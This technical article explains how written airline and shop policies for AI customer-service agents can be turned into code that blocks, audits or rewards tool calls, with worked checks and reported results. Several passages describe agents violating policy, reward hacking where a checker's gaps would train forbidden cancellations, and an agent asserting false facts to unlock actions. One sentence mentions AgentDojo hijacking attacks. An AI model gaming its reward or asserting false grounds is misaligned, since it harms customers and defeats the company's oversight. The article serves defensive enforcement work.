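# Turning Written Company Policies into Code That Checks and Rewards AI Service Agents

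## What a policy checker is and what it is used for

A policy checker is a program that decides whether each action taken by an AI customer-service agent complied with the company's written rules. The agent is a large language model with access to the company's software. It talks with customers in ordinary language and acts through tools, which are functions that do things like look up or cancel a reservation. The rules are in a document called the operator policy, which says when the agent may issue a refund, move a booking or change an account. (Reinforcement-learning researchers use "policy" to mean the model being trained.) Companies usually put the operator policy into the agent's instructions and leave the model to apply it. A checker turns part of the document into code, so that deciding whether a particular refund complied no longer depends on how well the model interpreted the rules.

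### The simulated service desk

Much of the research on checkers uses two simulated service desks, an airline and an online shop, from the 2024 benchmark τ-bench. Each desk has an operator policy, a database, a set of tools and a simulated customer, played by a second language model with private instructions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised both desks and added a third for telephone support, where the customer also has tools and can switch off airplane mode when the agent asks. Its airline desk has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which the agent reads with six tools and changes with six others. *T1-Bench* (2026) also combines role-playing customers, executable tools and domain policies, across a range of services.

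A state-changing call is a call to one of the writing tools. Checkers deal mostly with these calls, since a lookup doesn't change the customer's booking.

The airline policy has a few rules on changes and cancellations that look simple and are awkward to encode. In substance they run as follows:

- The agent may not change the flights of a basic-economy reservation, basic economy being the cheapest fare.
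- The agent may change the cabin of any reservation, basic economy included, as long as the flights stay the same.
- The agent may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline itself cancelled the flight. Outside those cases it may still cancel a business-class reservation, but an economy or basic-economy one only if the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason. Once the customer has flown part of the trip, the agent may not cancel at all.

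If the flight rule were shortened to "Basic economy cannot be modified", it would also forbid the cabin change, and a programmer working from that version would write the wrong check.

One τ-bench task depends on these rules. A customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, or to cancel and rebook if the airline will not change the flight. It is 15:00 on 15 May 2024. The agent looks up the reservation and finds that it is basic economy and was made at 18:00 the day before. The agent must refuse to change the flight, but it may cancel the reservation and make a new one because only 21 hours have passed since the booking. Four hours later, the same cancellation would break the policy unless the customer had insurance that covered it or the airline had cancelled the flight.

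### Scoring by the final database

τ-bench grades a conversation mainly by final-state comparison. Each task comes with a reference answer, a list of the state-changing calls that a correct agent would make. The evaluator applies those calls to a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database that the conversation left behind. For the airline and the shop there is a further test of whether the agent told the customer what the customer needed to know, and *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a work on training such agents, counts a task as solved only when both tests succeed. Telephone support works differently. There Barres and colleagues run small assertion functions on the final state, for instance one that tests whether the customer's phone has service.

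The method takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and lets the agent choose how it talks and what it looks up. In the San Francisco task, only the cancelled reservation and the new one count.

Service agents also need to be consistent, which an average success rate does not measure. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of k attempts. If an agent succeeds in three of five attempts at a task, pass^1 is 0.6 but pass^2 is only 0.3, because both attempts succeed in only three of the ten pairs. The benchmark averages these figures over all tasks. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran GPT 5.4 without any safeguard, and its score fell from 0.640 at pass^1 to 0.460 at pass^4 on the airline desk, and from 0.384 to 0.193 in telephone support.

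Final-state comparison is reliable only if its reference answers are correct. Princeton University's agent leaderboard keeps a cleaned version of the original airline tasks, which retains 26 of the 50, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*. Some of the others were dropped because their answer keys contradict the policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would fail such a task, and training on the score would push it towards the violation. The simulated customer also adds noise. When Barres and colleagues had people annotate 100 airline conversations, they found 13 in which the customer model made an error serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task.

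### Tools that execute forbidden calls

The shop's software often blocks a forbidden cancellation by itself. Its cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. The airline's cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists before cancelling it. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) call tools like the airline's policy-permissive. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, as the airline agent, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong without any tool error, so the transcript looked like a success.

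Final-state comparison catches these failures, but it needs a reference answer written in advance. Live conversations don't have one, and neither do new training tasks until somebody writes it. The comparison also gives only one result for the whole conversation, so it doesn't show which call broke which rule, and it misses violations in conversations that still end with the right database state. A policy check needs only the call, the written rule and the facts on record.

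Rule violations by agents are not rare, though their frequency depends on the agent and on how the rules are read. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter agent, small by commercial standards, and found that 234 of its 353 state-changing airline calls (66.3%) violated at least one clause they had encoded. At the shop, the figure was 30.8%. Stronger models do better but still break rules. Reddy and colleagues' checks rejected calls by GPT-5.2 in 43 of 250 airline runs, though some of those rejections may have been mistakes.

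### Blocking, auditing and rewarding

The same code can block a call before it runs, audit a finished transcript, or supply a score for training. It can mistakenly pass a call that the policy forbids (a false accept) or fail one that the policy allows (a false reject). The harm from each error depends on how the code is used.

A checker that blocks tool calls is called a gate. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database and returns "allow" or "reject". If the gate rejects a call, the tool does not run. The agent receives the reason instead of the tool's result and may try something else. Because the gate reads the database, the customer's account of events does not affect its decision. In one airline task, the customer misstates the timing to get a cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in 16 of 16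 runs, and agents without it did so in at most 1 of 16.

A false accept at a gate lets through a forbidden refund or cancellation, which the company may not be able to undo. A false reject denies a customer something the policy allows. One of Reddy and colleagues' gates rejected 42 baggage changes, but 40 of them were in the reference answers, so nearly every rejection was a mistake. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a set of guards in ordinary code, on the airline desk. It raised GPT 5.4's pass^1 from 0.865 to 0.969 on tasks where the agent should refuse, but lowered it from 0.433 to 0.212 on tasks where the agent should make a change. False rejects would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that gives up after a correct rejection.

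An audit happens after the conversation and does not affect it. People, language models or code can do the auditing. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, had people read τ-bench transcripts and classify the agents' errors, which included policy violations such as trying to exchange items from an order whose status was no longer "delivered". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a language model to check each run against a list of constraints and grade the severity of any violations. Code is cheaper than either method and gives the same verdict each time it checks the same conversation.

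Errors in an audit distort its statistics, sometimes by a lot. A false accept hides a violation from the company, and a false reject wastes a reviewer's time or makes the agent look worse than it is. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit consent before a change, and the violation rate that Yu and colleagues measured falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if a single "yes" may cover a batch of calls. Still, no customer loses anything because of an audit error, and anyone who doubts the figure can check the transcripts.

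Training is the use of a policy checker in which its errors multiply. Reinforcement learning improves a model using scores instead of examples of correct behaviour. In a form common for language models, the agent attempts the same task several times and each attempt receives a score. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. (An attempt's advantage is its score relative to the group's average.) *MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that talk with a user and call tools, with tests that include both τ-bench and its successor.

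Suppose the score combines the checker's verdict with a measure of whether the customer got what she asked for, and the checker lacks the 24-hour rule. The San Francisco customer calls two days after booking, without insurance. In most attempts the agent refuses to cancel, but in a few it cancels anyway. The checker passes all of them, and the customer gets what she asked for only when the agent cancels, so the forbidden cancellations score above average. Training then makes them more common in the next round of attempts. A gate with the same gap would have let through only the violations that the agent was already inclined to commit.

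False rejects also affect what the agent learns. A single airline tool, `update_reservation_flights`, makes both flight changes and cabin changes. If a checker fails every use of it on a basic-economy reservation, attempts that make a permitted cabin change will score below attempts that refuse one, and the agent will learn to refuse. Errors that favour one behaviour over another in this way do more harm than errors that affect every attempt at a task equally, which don't change how any attempt scores relative to the average.

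### From gates to rewards

Most published systems are gates or auditors. A practical reason, according to Kang and colleagues, is that companies often cannot fine-tune the strongest models, which are large and closed, while a run-time safeguard needs no retraining. As a result, most of the evidence on checkers comes from agents that did not change during testing.

Much of the work on using policy checkers as gates also applies to using them as rewards. Translating a clause into code is the same task for both uses, and many of the mistakes are the same. When Yu and colleagues had a language model translate the rule that the agent must authenticate the customer before any action, the resulting code blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. This code stops every conversation when used as a gate, and as a reward it would penalise every agent that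 did its job properly. Methods for finding such defects apply to both uses, as does the principle of taking facts from the database rather than from what the customer or the agent claims.

The gains in task success from gates do not carry over to rewards. With four gates in place, gpt-4o-mini's success on the airline desk rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and Reddy and colleagues saw almost the same rise when they repeated the test with new random seeds. A gate keeps the database intact and immediately returns a reason to the agent, and they acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from that message. With a reward, the forbidden call runs, the conversation continues from a wrong database, and the agent receives a lower score at the end.

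A gate's measured accuracy also cannot be assumed to hold during training. The best gate in the same study rejected 161 calls, all correctly, but this figure leaves out the violations it let through, which an agent can learn to exploit during training. It covers only the calls that particular agents made. Training changes which calls an agent makes, so anyone who uses the checker as a reward has to measure both wrong rejections and missed violations again on the trained agent.

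Gates also cover less of the policy than a reward may need. They run when the agent proposes a guarded call, but some rules concern the steps between those calls. Kang and colleagues classify 54.0% of the requirements in the telephone-support policy as ordered steps, compared with 4.7% in the airline policy, and an agent may work through a sequence of diagnosis and instruction without making a state-changing call. A reward could take these steps into account because the whole transcript is available by then, but someone has to write those checks separately from the gate.

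An agent can also do too little. Under the gate of Yu and colleagues, the share of state-changing airline calls that violated policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, but the number of such calls also fell from 353 to 116. That drop in calls may be acceptable when the checker is used as a gate. But a reward based only on verdicts on state-changing calls would not penalize an agent that never changes the database, because it would have no such calls to violate policy.

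## Sorting the policy into rules that code can and cannot check

Before writing a check, someone has to decide what each clause of the operator policy requires and what evidence would show that an agent complied. A clause is the smallest part of the policy that an agent can obey or break separately from the rest.

### Splitting the document into clauses

A policy sentence rarely contains exactly one clause. In the original airline policy, which Mishra and colleagues reprint in full, one sentence allows reservations outside basic economy to change flights as long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same. This sentence contains three clauses because an agent could violate one condition while meeting the others, for example by keeping both cities but changing a round trip to a one-way trip. Other sentences contain no clauses, such as the statement that each user has a profile with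 an email address and payment methods, which describes the database and cannot be violated by an agent.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026), a paper on voice assistants in cars, uses a language model to split compound rules until each has one condition and one remedy. Alternative conditions, however, have to stay together in one clause. The airline allows a cancellation on any one of four grounds, so the clause should fail a cancellation when none of them applies. If a programmer made each ground a separate requirement, the agent could cancel only when all four held.

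Each clause must then be linked to the tools it governs, because the policy describes business actions, the checker examines function calls, and the two don't match one to one. Yu and colleagues attached their basic-economy predicate (a function that returns true or false from a call and the facts on record) to every use of `update_reservation_flights`, including cabin changes. Of the 234 airline violations they counted, 10 were cabin changes that the policy allows and that broke no other clause they had encoded. The entry for this clause should therefore name the tool and apply only when the flights in the call's arguments differ from the booked ones.

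### The evidence behind a verdict

A check can use the tool call's arguments, the database, the agent's earlier calls, what the customer said and what the agent said. If these aren't enough to tell whether the agent followed a rule, somebody has to use judgement. The table sorts eleven airline clauses by the evidence they need and labels each one as a prohibition, a precondition or an obligation. A call breaks a prohibition if a given condition holds, and breaks a precondition if a given condition doesn't hold. An obligation requires an action that the agent might otherwise leave out.

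| Clause, in substance | Tools | Evidence | Kind of rule | Intended check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reservation has at most five passengers | `book_reservation` | arguments | prohibition | code |
| Every payment method is already in the customer's profile | `book_reservation`, `update_reservation_flights` | arguments, database | precondition | code |
| Basic-economy flights cannot change | `update_reservation_flights`, if the flights differ | arguments, database | prohibition | code |
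| Customers may add checked bags but not remove them | `update_reservation_baggages` | arguments, database | prohibition | code |
| No cancellation after the customer has flown a segment | `cancel_reservation` | database | prohibition | code |
| A cancellation needs one of four grounds | `cancel_reservation` | database, customer's stated reason | precondition | code, with a model to classify the reason |
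| The agent lists the details and obtains a "yes" before a change | all six writing tools | agent's words, customer's words | precondition | code for the "yes", a model for the list |
| The agent asks whether the customer wants travel insurance | `book_reservation` | agent's words | obligation | model |
| A certificate for a delay comes only after the agent changes or cancels the reservation | `send_certificate` | earlier calls, database, customer's complaint | precondition | code for the order of calls, a model for the complaint |
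| The agent transfers the customer if, and only if, the request is out of scope | `transfer_to_human_agents` | whole conversation, judgement | prohibition and obligation | model |
| The agent gives no subjective recommendations | none | agent's words, judgement | prohibition | guidance only |

How much of a policy code can check depends heavily on what evidence the code can read. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, divided the airline policy into requirements and classed about two thirds of them as procedural, covering consent, required lookups, summaries and the order of steps. A guard that sees only the arguments of the pending call cannot check these requirements. Their verifier is a language model that reads the whole conversation. When they removed the dialogue from its input, it passed no changes in 104 runs of tasks that required one, because it could no longer tell whether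 the customer had approved the change.

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) judged that conventional software techniques could enforce 74% of the requirements in three agent benchmarks, including τ²-bench, and that 95% of those enforceable requirements needed only simple checks, mostly validation of tool calls. Their figure is not directly comparable with Kang and colleagues' because they pooled three benchmarks and asked what any conventional technique could enforce, while Kang and colleagues asked what a guard could decide from a tool call's arguments alone. Code can also check a procedural rule if it keeps a log. For example, Yu and colleagues' gate finds the customer's consent in the customer's own messages without calling a model.

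But code is bad at interpreting conversation. Kang and colleagues describe an earlier system whose published airline policy searches messages for hand-picked keywords, so it can miss a customer's consent if she phrases it differently. If the evidence column lists "customer's words" for a rule, a code check for that rule may be unreliable.

### Prohibitions, preconditions and missing facts

A prohibition and a precondition can express the same clause. For example, "fail a cancellation if a segment has been flown" and "fail a cancellation unless no segment has been flown" give the same verdict when the record shows whether a segment has been flown, but different verdicts when it doesn't.

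Suppose an agent calls `cancel_reservation` without looking up the reservation, and the checker, like the gate of Yu and colleagues, uses only facts from tool results and the customer's turns. The record then contains nothing about flown segments. A prohibition on cancelling trips with flown segments would let the call through, because no flown segment is on record. A precondition that the trip be unused would block the call until the agent looked up the reservation and the result showed that no segment had been flown. This is why their compiler, which uses a language model to extract rules, favours preconditions for clauses about consent and authorisation.

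A silent pass leaves no trace in the log, so it can persist for a long time. Yu and colleagues found this problem on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hijacking attempts through planted text. One version of their compiler attached a prohibition on unknown recipients to tools that have no `recipient` argument, so the predicate had no value to check and never fired. Under that version, 15 attacks succeeded in the benchmark's messaging environment, all through tools with this mismatch.

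In training, the silent pass would also favour agents that don't look up the reservation, because an agent that sees a flown segment and cancels anyway fails the prohibition, while one that cancels without looking passes. Preconditions err in the opposite direction, since a checker that cannot parse the lookup's result rejects every legitimate cancellation. A checker that queries the database itself avoids both problems for facts stored there, but facts that exist only in the conversation can still be missing.

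A checker can easily mistake silence about a condition for evidence that the condition doesn't apply. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a checker with a list of troubleshooting steps that a telephone-support agent should try before giving up. A language model writes the list, and by default it turns "enable roaming" into a step that counts as settled if the user is not travelling. The step then looks settled even when nobody has asked about travel. The model's prompt therefore includes an instruction that a condition nobody discussed is not ruled out. With this instruction, the model adds a separate step for asking whether the user is travelling.

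### Duties to act

Prohibitions and preconditions apply to calls the agent makes, but an agent breaks an obligation by failing to do something, so there may be no call to check.

Often the programmer can attach the duty to a later call. For example, asking about travel insurance can be a precondition on `book_reservation`, so that a booking fails if the agent hasn't asked. *Think Before You Act* does this for troubleshooting by checking for required steps the agent hasn't done when it tries to transfer the customer to a human. How well this works depends on the domain. In offline tests on the airline desk, the same check flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that the agent had otherwise solved, and the airline version doesn't use it.

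Bouchekir and colleagues go further and compute the missing action. One rule in their in-car policy requires the assistant, when it turns on the air conditioning, to close every window that is more than 20% open. Their compiler first records the rule's type, in this case an automatic action (the other types are precondition, confirmation, prohibition, disclosure, constraint and selection), and the tool that triggers it. It then translates the rule into five parts:

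- a tool that reads the relevant state, `get_vehicle_window_positions`
- a pattern for the fields to inspect, `window_*_position`
- a comparison, "greater than"
- a threshold, 20
- a template for the call that the agent owes, `open_close_window(<item>, 0)`

Once an agent has used the trigger tool or proposes to use it, the program works out which calls are still owed. In a simplified form of their notation,

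Ω = { ω(x) : s(x) > 20 } \ (E ∪ A)

The variable x ranges over the windows, s(x) is the estimated position of window x after the proposed actions, and ω(x) is the call that closes it. E holds the calls that the agent has already made, and A holds the calls in its current proposal. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, a proposal that only turns on the air conditioning is missing two calls, to close the driver's and the passenger's windows. The program returns both calls to the agent, ready to execute, with the readings that triggered them. If the proposal also opened all the windows to 50%, every window's estimated position would be 50%, and the agent would need to make four closing calls. A reverse check flags actions on windows that the rule exempts.

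This form suits a duty triggered by a recorded value. If the compiler cannot match the required call to the tool's real parameters, it drops the executable version and keeps the rule as advisory. The airline's duty to transfer a customer who wants to cancel a partly flown trip fits only partly, because the database records the flown segment but not the customer's wish to cancel, which is in the conversation. Bouchekir and colleagues found the same limit with the assistant's questions to the driver. Code could confirm that the assistant had asked and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

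Their whole system solved 53.3% of 30 hidden tasks in all three attempts, against 50.0% for the organisers' baseline, a modest gain of one task. The method of translating duties into code is worth borrowing for its precision, but the benchmark score does not show how much it contributes.

### Choices of reading

A checker returns a verdict in every case, so its writer has to settle questions that the policy's wording leaves open. In the airline policy, the most consequential question is what counts as consent. The version that Barres and colleagues publish requires the agent to "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed" before updating the booking database. Suppose the agent lists a cabin upgrade and an extra bag in one message, the customer says yes, and the agent makes both changes. The agent has complied if one "yes" can cover both changes, but if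 each change needs its own, the "yes" covers only the upgrade and the call that adds the bag is a violation.

This choice alone explains the difference between the two violation rates that Yu and colleagues report for the same airline transcripts, 66.3% per change and 36.8% per batch. Judging per batch moves about 104 of the 353 calls from violation to compliance, although the agent's actions are the same. By comparison, the cabin changes wrongly marked as violations accounted for 10. At the shop, the rate falls from 30.8% per change to 13.6% per batch.

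The choice of reading also affects comparisons between systems. With the gate, the agent solved the task without any recorded violation in 47.8% of shop conversations. Without it, the share was 41.0% on the per-change reading and 47.1% on the batch reading. The gate's gain is clear on the per-change reading, but the difference on the batch reading could easily be chance. On the airline desk, the gain holds on both readings.

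Yu and colleagues think the wording supports the per-change reading, and they add the strict corollary that even a failed call uses up the customer's "yes". In one of their transcripts, a customer confirmed a booking, the call failed on a data-format error, and the gate blocked the agent's retry. The agent told the customer it could not complete the booking and transferred her to a human. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent retrying on its own may drift from what the customer approved. That concern is fair when a retry changes the details, but a retry that only corrects a date format arguably still has the customer's consent.

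The per-change reading is also easier to program, because the code only has to count confirmations. To check the batch reading faithfully, the code must also determine which changes the agent listed before the customer answered. Yu and colleagues leave the listing requirement out of their checker because they consider it not machine-checkable. A company should not decide what counts as consent by what is convenient to code. If the verdict becomes a reward, the per-change reading will train agents to ask before every change, and customers will notice the repeated requests.

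Smaller ambiguities turn up throughout the document:

- The confirmation clause gives a list of covered actions in brackets, and cancellation is not on it. If the list is only illustrative, cancellations need a "yes" too, and the compiled rule of Yu and colleagues requires one. The original policy lists "upgrading" the cabin where the revised one has "changing" it, so a literal reader of the older text would not ask for consent to a downgrade.
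- A compensation clause applies if the customer is a silver or gold member or has insurance or flies business, "and complains about cancelled flights". The comma before "and" shows that the complaint is always necessary. In Python, `member or insured or business and complains` groups the last two terms, so a direct transcription would allow a certificate for a silver member who never complained.
- The agent may not cancel once a segment is "already used". The database has a separate status for a flight that has taken off but not landed, and the programmer must decide whether that counts.
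- The shop's agent should check that an order is delivered before accepting a return. If it skips the lookup and the order happens to be delivered, the outcome complies and the procedure does not.

People disagree about such cases too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic evaluators with human labels on τ²-bench conversations. On policy compliance, raw agreement between the human annotators was 0.65 to 0.74, and their labels converged only after the researchers narrowed the question to outcomes. No automatic evaluator agreed with the labels better than a rule that called every conversation compliant. A checker that disagrees with human labels may therefore be wrong or may be based on a different reading of the policy, and nobody can tell which unless the checker's author wrote that reading down.

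### Deciding how to check each clause

Once the reading and the evidence for each clause are fixed, the next step is to choose how to check it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts rules for coding agents into four groups. The same sorting can be used for service desks, although the rules in *TellOnce* come from users' corrections and not from a company document. Code checks a rule if it can determine compliance directly, and a model checks it if compliance depends on meaning. If a rule is clear but no check proves reliable, it stays in the agent's instructions as guidance only. If its meaning is still ambiguous, the rule is inactive, so the agent does not see it and nothing checks it.

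They reserve code for simple rules that apply everywhere and have no conditions or exceptions. This is stricter than a service desk needs. It would exclude the airline's cancellation grounds, even though code can check the booking time and cabin in the database. The inactive outcome also needs adapting. A company can't ignore its own rule because the wording is unclear, so an ambiguous clause should go back to the policy's owner, and the checker should give no verdict on it until the owner clarifies it.

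For every rule that gets a check, Zhou and colleagues specify when the rule applies, at what stage to check it, what evidence the check needs, and what counts as compliance and as violation. They also require the check to keep the rule's original meaning and exceptions, even where a simpler requirement would be easier to verify. A check can return "satisfied", "violated", "not applicable" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when evidence is missing, and that result does not count as compliance.

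*Think Before You Act* sorts rules by where the evidence comes from, so a single clause can be split between code and a model. Code computes what the tool records can establish, such as dates, amounts and counts, and a separate model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. The airline policy produced 86 such questions. A filter dropped 17 of them because the model confidently reported a violation on more than 10% of a tool's calls in development runs. The filter rests on the assumption that the evidence could not settle those questions, but a question can also raise many flags because agents often break the rule. The agent that Yu and colleagues tested violated at least one clause in most of its airline changes, so a filter of this kind could discard the rules that most need enforcing. Reading the flagged calls before dropping a question would help show whether the agent broke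 the rule or the evidence was inadequate.

### The clause list

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends turning each clause into a predicate over individual events, and fencing off the parts that are open to interpretation with their cost stated. A written list of clauses is the natural place to do both. An entry for the confirmation clause might look like this:

- **Clause:** the exact sentence, with the version of the policy it comes from.
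- **Reading:** one "yes" covers every change listed in the message it answers. A failed call does not use it up if the retry makes the same change.
- **Evidence:** the agent's last message before the "yes", the customer's reply, the arguments of each later call.
- **Tools:** all six writing tools, including cancellation and certificates.
- **Check:** code for the presence of a "yes", a model for whether the list matched the calls.
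- **Open point:** the per-change reading would raise the measured violation rate, by 29.5 percentage points in the transcripts of Yu and colleagues.

Clauses marked as guidance only or inactive stay on the list. Without them, a checker that covered only half the policy would seem to cover all of it.

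## Writing the checks by hand

A check written by hand can be only a few lines long. Most of the work is finding out which facts it needs and making sure they were true at the time of the call.

### Two checks in pseudocode

The first check covers the airline's cancellation rule. In the code, `now` is the time in the simulation, `db` is the database just before the call, and `log` holds what has happened in the conversation so far.

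```
def may_cancel(call, db, now, log):
    r = db.reservations[call.reservation_id]
    if any(f.status in ("flying", "landed") for f in r.flights):
        return False
    if r.cabin == "business":
        return True
    if now - r.created_at <= hours(24):
        return True
    if any(f.status == "cancelled" for f in r.flights):
        return True
    return r.has_insurance and log.customer_reason in ("health", "weather")
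```

The test for flown flights comes first because it overrides all four grounds for cancelling. If the business-class test came first, a customer could fly out in business class and then cancel the whole trip. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) encodes the same rule and lists health and weather as the reasons insurance covers.

Suppose the agent tries to cancel two economy reservations at 15:00 on 15 May 2024. The first cost $310, and the customer booked it at 16:30 the day before, without insurance. The second cost $640. The customer booked it at 10:00 on 12 May, has insurance, and wants to cancel because of a friend's wedding.

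| Test | $310 reservation | $640 reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Has a flight departed? | no | no |
| Business class? | no | no |
| Booked within 24 hours? | yes, 22.5 hours ago | no, 77 hours ago |
| Did the airline cancel a flight? | not needed | no |
| Insurance that covers the reason? | not needed | no, a wedding doesn't count |
| Verdict | allowed | forbidden |

The second check covers returns at the shop, where a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

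```
def may_return(call, db):
    order = db.orders[call.order_id]
    if order.status != "delivered":
        return False
    target = call.payment_method_id
    if target == paid_with(order):
        return True
    methods = db.users[order.user_id].payment_methods
    return target in methods and methods[target].source == "gift_card"
```

Mishra and colleagues reprint a τ-bench conversation that can serve as a test. The customer, Mei Davis, paid with a Mastercard, `credit_card_1061405`, and wants to return a $54.04 water bottle. The agent sends the refund to the Mastercard, so the check passes the call. If the agent had sent the refund to `gift_card_7711` (an invented number), the check would have failed the call, because the Mastercard is the only payment method in her profile.

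Customers can switch to another payment method while an order is pending, and the shop then refunds the first one. If the helper `paid_with` took the first payment in the order's history, it would approve a later refund to a card the shop had already refunded.

### Facts the check needs besides the arguments

The checks have to use the simulation's clock. With the computer's clock, every booking looks years old and the 24-hour ground for cancelling never applies. Flight times can also cause errors, because the airline lists them in local time. A flight that leaves Los Angeles at 13:00 local time leaves at 16:00 Eastern. The simulation's clock is set to 15:00 Eastern, so a direct comparison would count that flight as already departed. `may_cancel` avoids the conversion by reading the flight's status.

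The check also needs the database from before the call. When the agent returned Davis's water bottle, the order's status changed from "delivered" to "return requested". The agent then tried to exchange her pet bed and office chair from the same order, and the tool rejected the call. A checker that compared the whole transcript with the final database would fail the return as well, because the order's status is no longer "delivered". To score a finished conversation correctly, the checker must start from the initial database and replay the calls in order, testing each one before executing it.

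τ²-bench scores an agent by replaying its recorded calls in a fresh environment that has no gate. Before the replay, Reddy and colleagues therefore delete every call the gate rejected, since the evaluator might otherwise carry out a cancellation that the gate had stopped. In training without a gate, the forbidden call runs, so it has to stay in the replay.

Some rules depend on earlier tool calls. The airline sends a certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, and a customer can qualify because she was booked in business class before that change. The rules of Palumbo and colleagues therefore use the earlier cabin, which requires keeping an older version of the reservation as well as the current one.

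The log must also separate calls that succeeded from calls that failed. At the shop, Palumbo and colleagues lock an order after the agent cancels it, changes its items, or returns or exchanges something from it, but a failed attempt doesn't lock it. Because of a bug, a shop gate by Reddy and colleagues didn't make this distinction and blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted. On eight shop tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without the gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

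An agent can violate a policy through steps that are each allowed, so checks on amount limits need running totals. For example, compensation for a cancelled flight is $100 per passenger, so a couple can receive $200. An agent that sends them $150 twice stays under the limit on each call but pays out $300. To catch this, the check has to add the new amount to what the agent has already sent for the same flight.

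All of these facts should come from tool results or the customer's messages, never from the agent's claims. If the agent writes "since the airline cancelled your flight" and the checker records a cancelled flight, the agent can give itself permission for any cancellation. Reinforcement learning would then make the agent write that sentence more often. The customer's messages are good evidence of her consent and reasons, but the booking time should come from the database. Palumbo and colleagues apply the same principle to a coding agent that must run a security scan before publishing code. Their rule looks for "PASS" in the scanner's output and ignores what the agent reports about the scan.

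The agent's messages are still evidence of what it told the customer. In the shop rules of Palumbo and colleagues, an earlier "yes" can count for a later call if the agent's proposal matched that call's arguments. Their much looser airline rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, even one about a different reservation. Both the per-change and the batch readings of the consent clause are stricter than this. If the airline rule were used in a reward, an agent could get one "yes" at the start and never ask again.

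### Four gates in ordinary code

The four gates that Reddy and colleagues tested on the airline desk are short Python functions of this kind:

- The cancellation gate applies the fare, timing, insurance and flown-segment rules.
- The baggage gate rejects updates that misprice the free bags or remove bags.
- The passenger gate rejects any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate rejects a change to any record that the agent has not looked up in the current session.

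The gates run in a fixed order, and the first rejection stops the call. If a gate crashes, the harness logs the error and lets the call through so faulty code doesn't block customers. This default is a bad choice for a reward because it would count a crash as compliance, so the verdict should be "unknown" instead.

Over five runs of all 50 airline tasks, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. In the repeat with new seeds and 15 runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

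The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Rejections didn't always help. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, and all five attempts failed.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. Reddy and colleagues also tested a set of five gates, the four above and one for basic economy, by removing one at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success, and removing any of the others raised it. Wrong rejections partly explain why removing the other gates helped, as with the baggage gate, but the audit may overcount them. It counts a rejection as wrong if the reference answer contains the same call, and by that measure 20 of the read-first gate's 90 rejections were wrong. An agent that makes the right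 change without first looking up the record breaks the gate's rule but still matches the reference, so at least some of the 20 rejections may have applied the rule correctly.

Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy, but they evaluated them on only one set of tasks, and their repeat used new seeds on the same tasks. They also didn't try the simpler alternative of stating the four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment was run only once, and the confidence interval for the gain starts just above zero.

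These are all results for gates, and so are the results for the solver, Datalog and sequence systems described below.

### Functions and fixed vocabularies

An ordinary function can express any clause that code can check. Functions are also easy to write and test, but very little can be proved about arbitrary code. A programmer has to try cases to find out whether two functions ever contradict each other, or whether one ever permits a cancellation after departure. Maintenance gets harder as exceptions accumulate, because the meaning can depend on the order of the lines, as in `may_cancel`, and because the person who owns the policy often can't read the code.

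A fixed vocabulary is more restrictive. An engineer writes a small set of predicates once, and each rule becomes an entry that names a tool, a predicate and its parameters:

```
tool:    return_delivered_order_items
require: status_is(order_id, "delivered")
```

The five-part template that Bouchekir and colleagues use for duties in the car works in much the same way. A person who doesn't program can review such entries, and software can verify that each predicate exists, that the tool has the named argument and that the types match. These checks catch a common silent error. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sapien* that a rule in the system of the same name had a misspelled parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. They note that comparing the rule with the tool's definition would have caught the mistake.

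When a clause doesn't fit the vocabulary, either an engineer extends the vocabulary or somebody forces the clause into the nearest existing predicate and loses an exception. The cancellation rule, for example, has four alternative grounds and one condition that overrides them, so simple tests can't express it unless they can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Established access-control languages such as Amazon's Cedar, in which language models have also written policies, have the necessary logic. But according to Palumbo and colleagues, these languages mainly serve decisions that depend on identity, group membership and the attributes of a resource much more than on what happened earlier.

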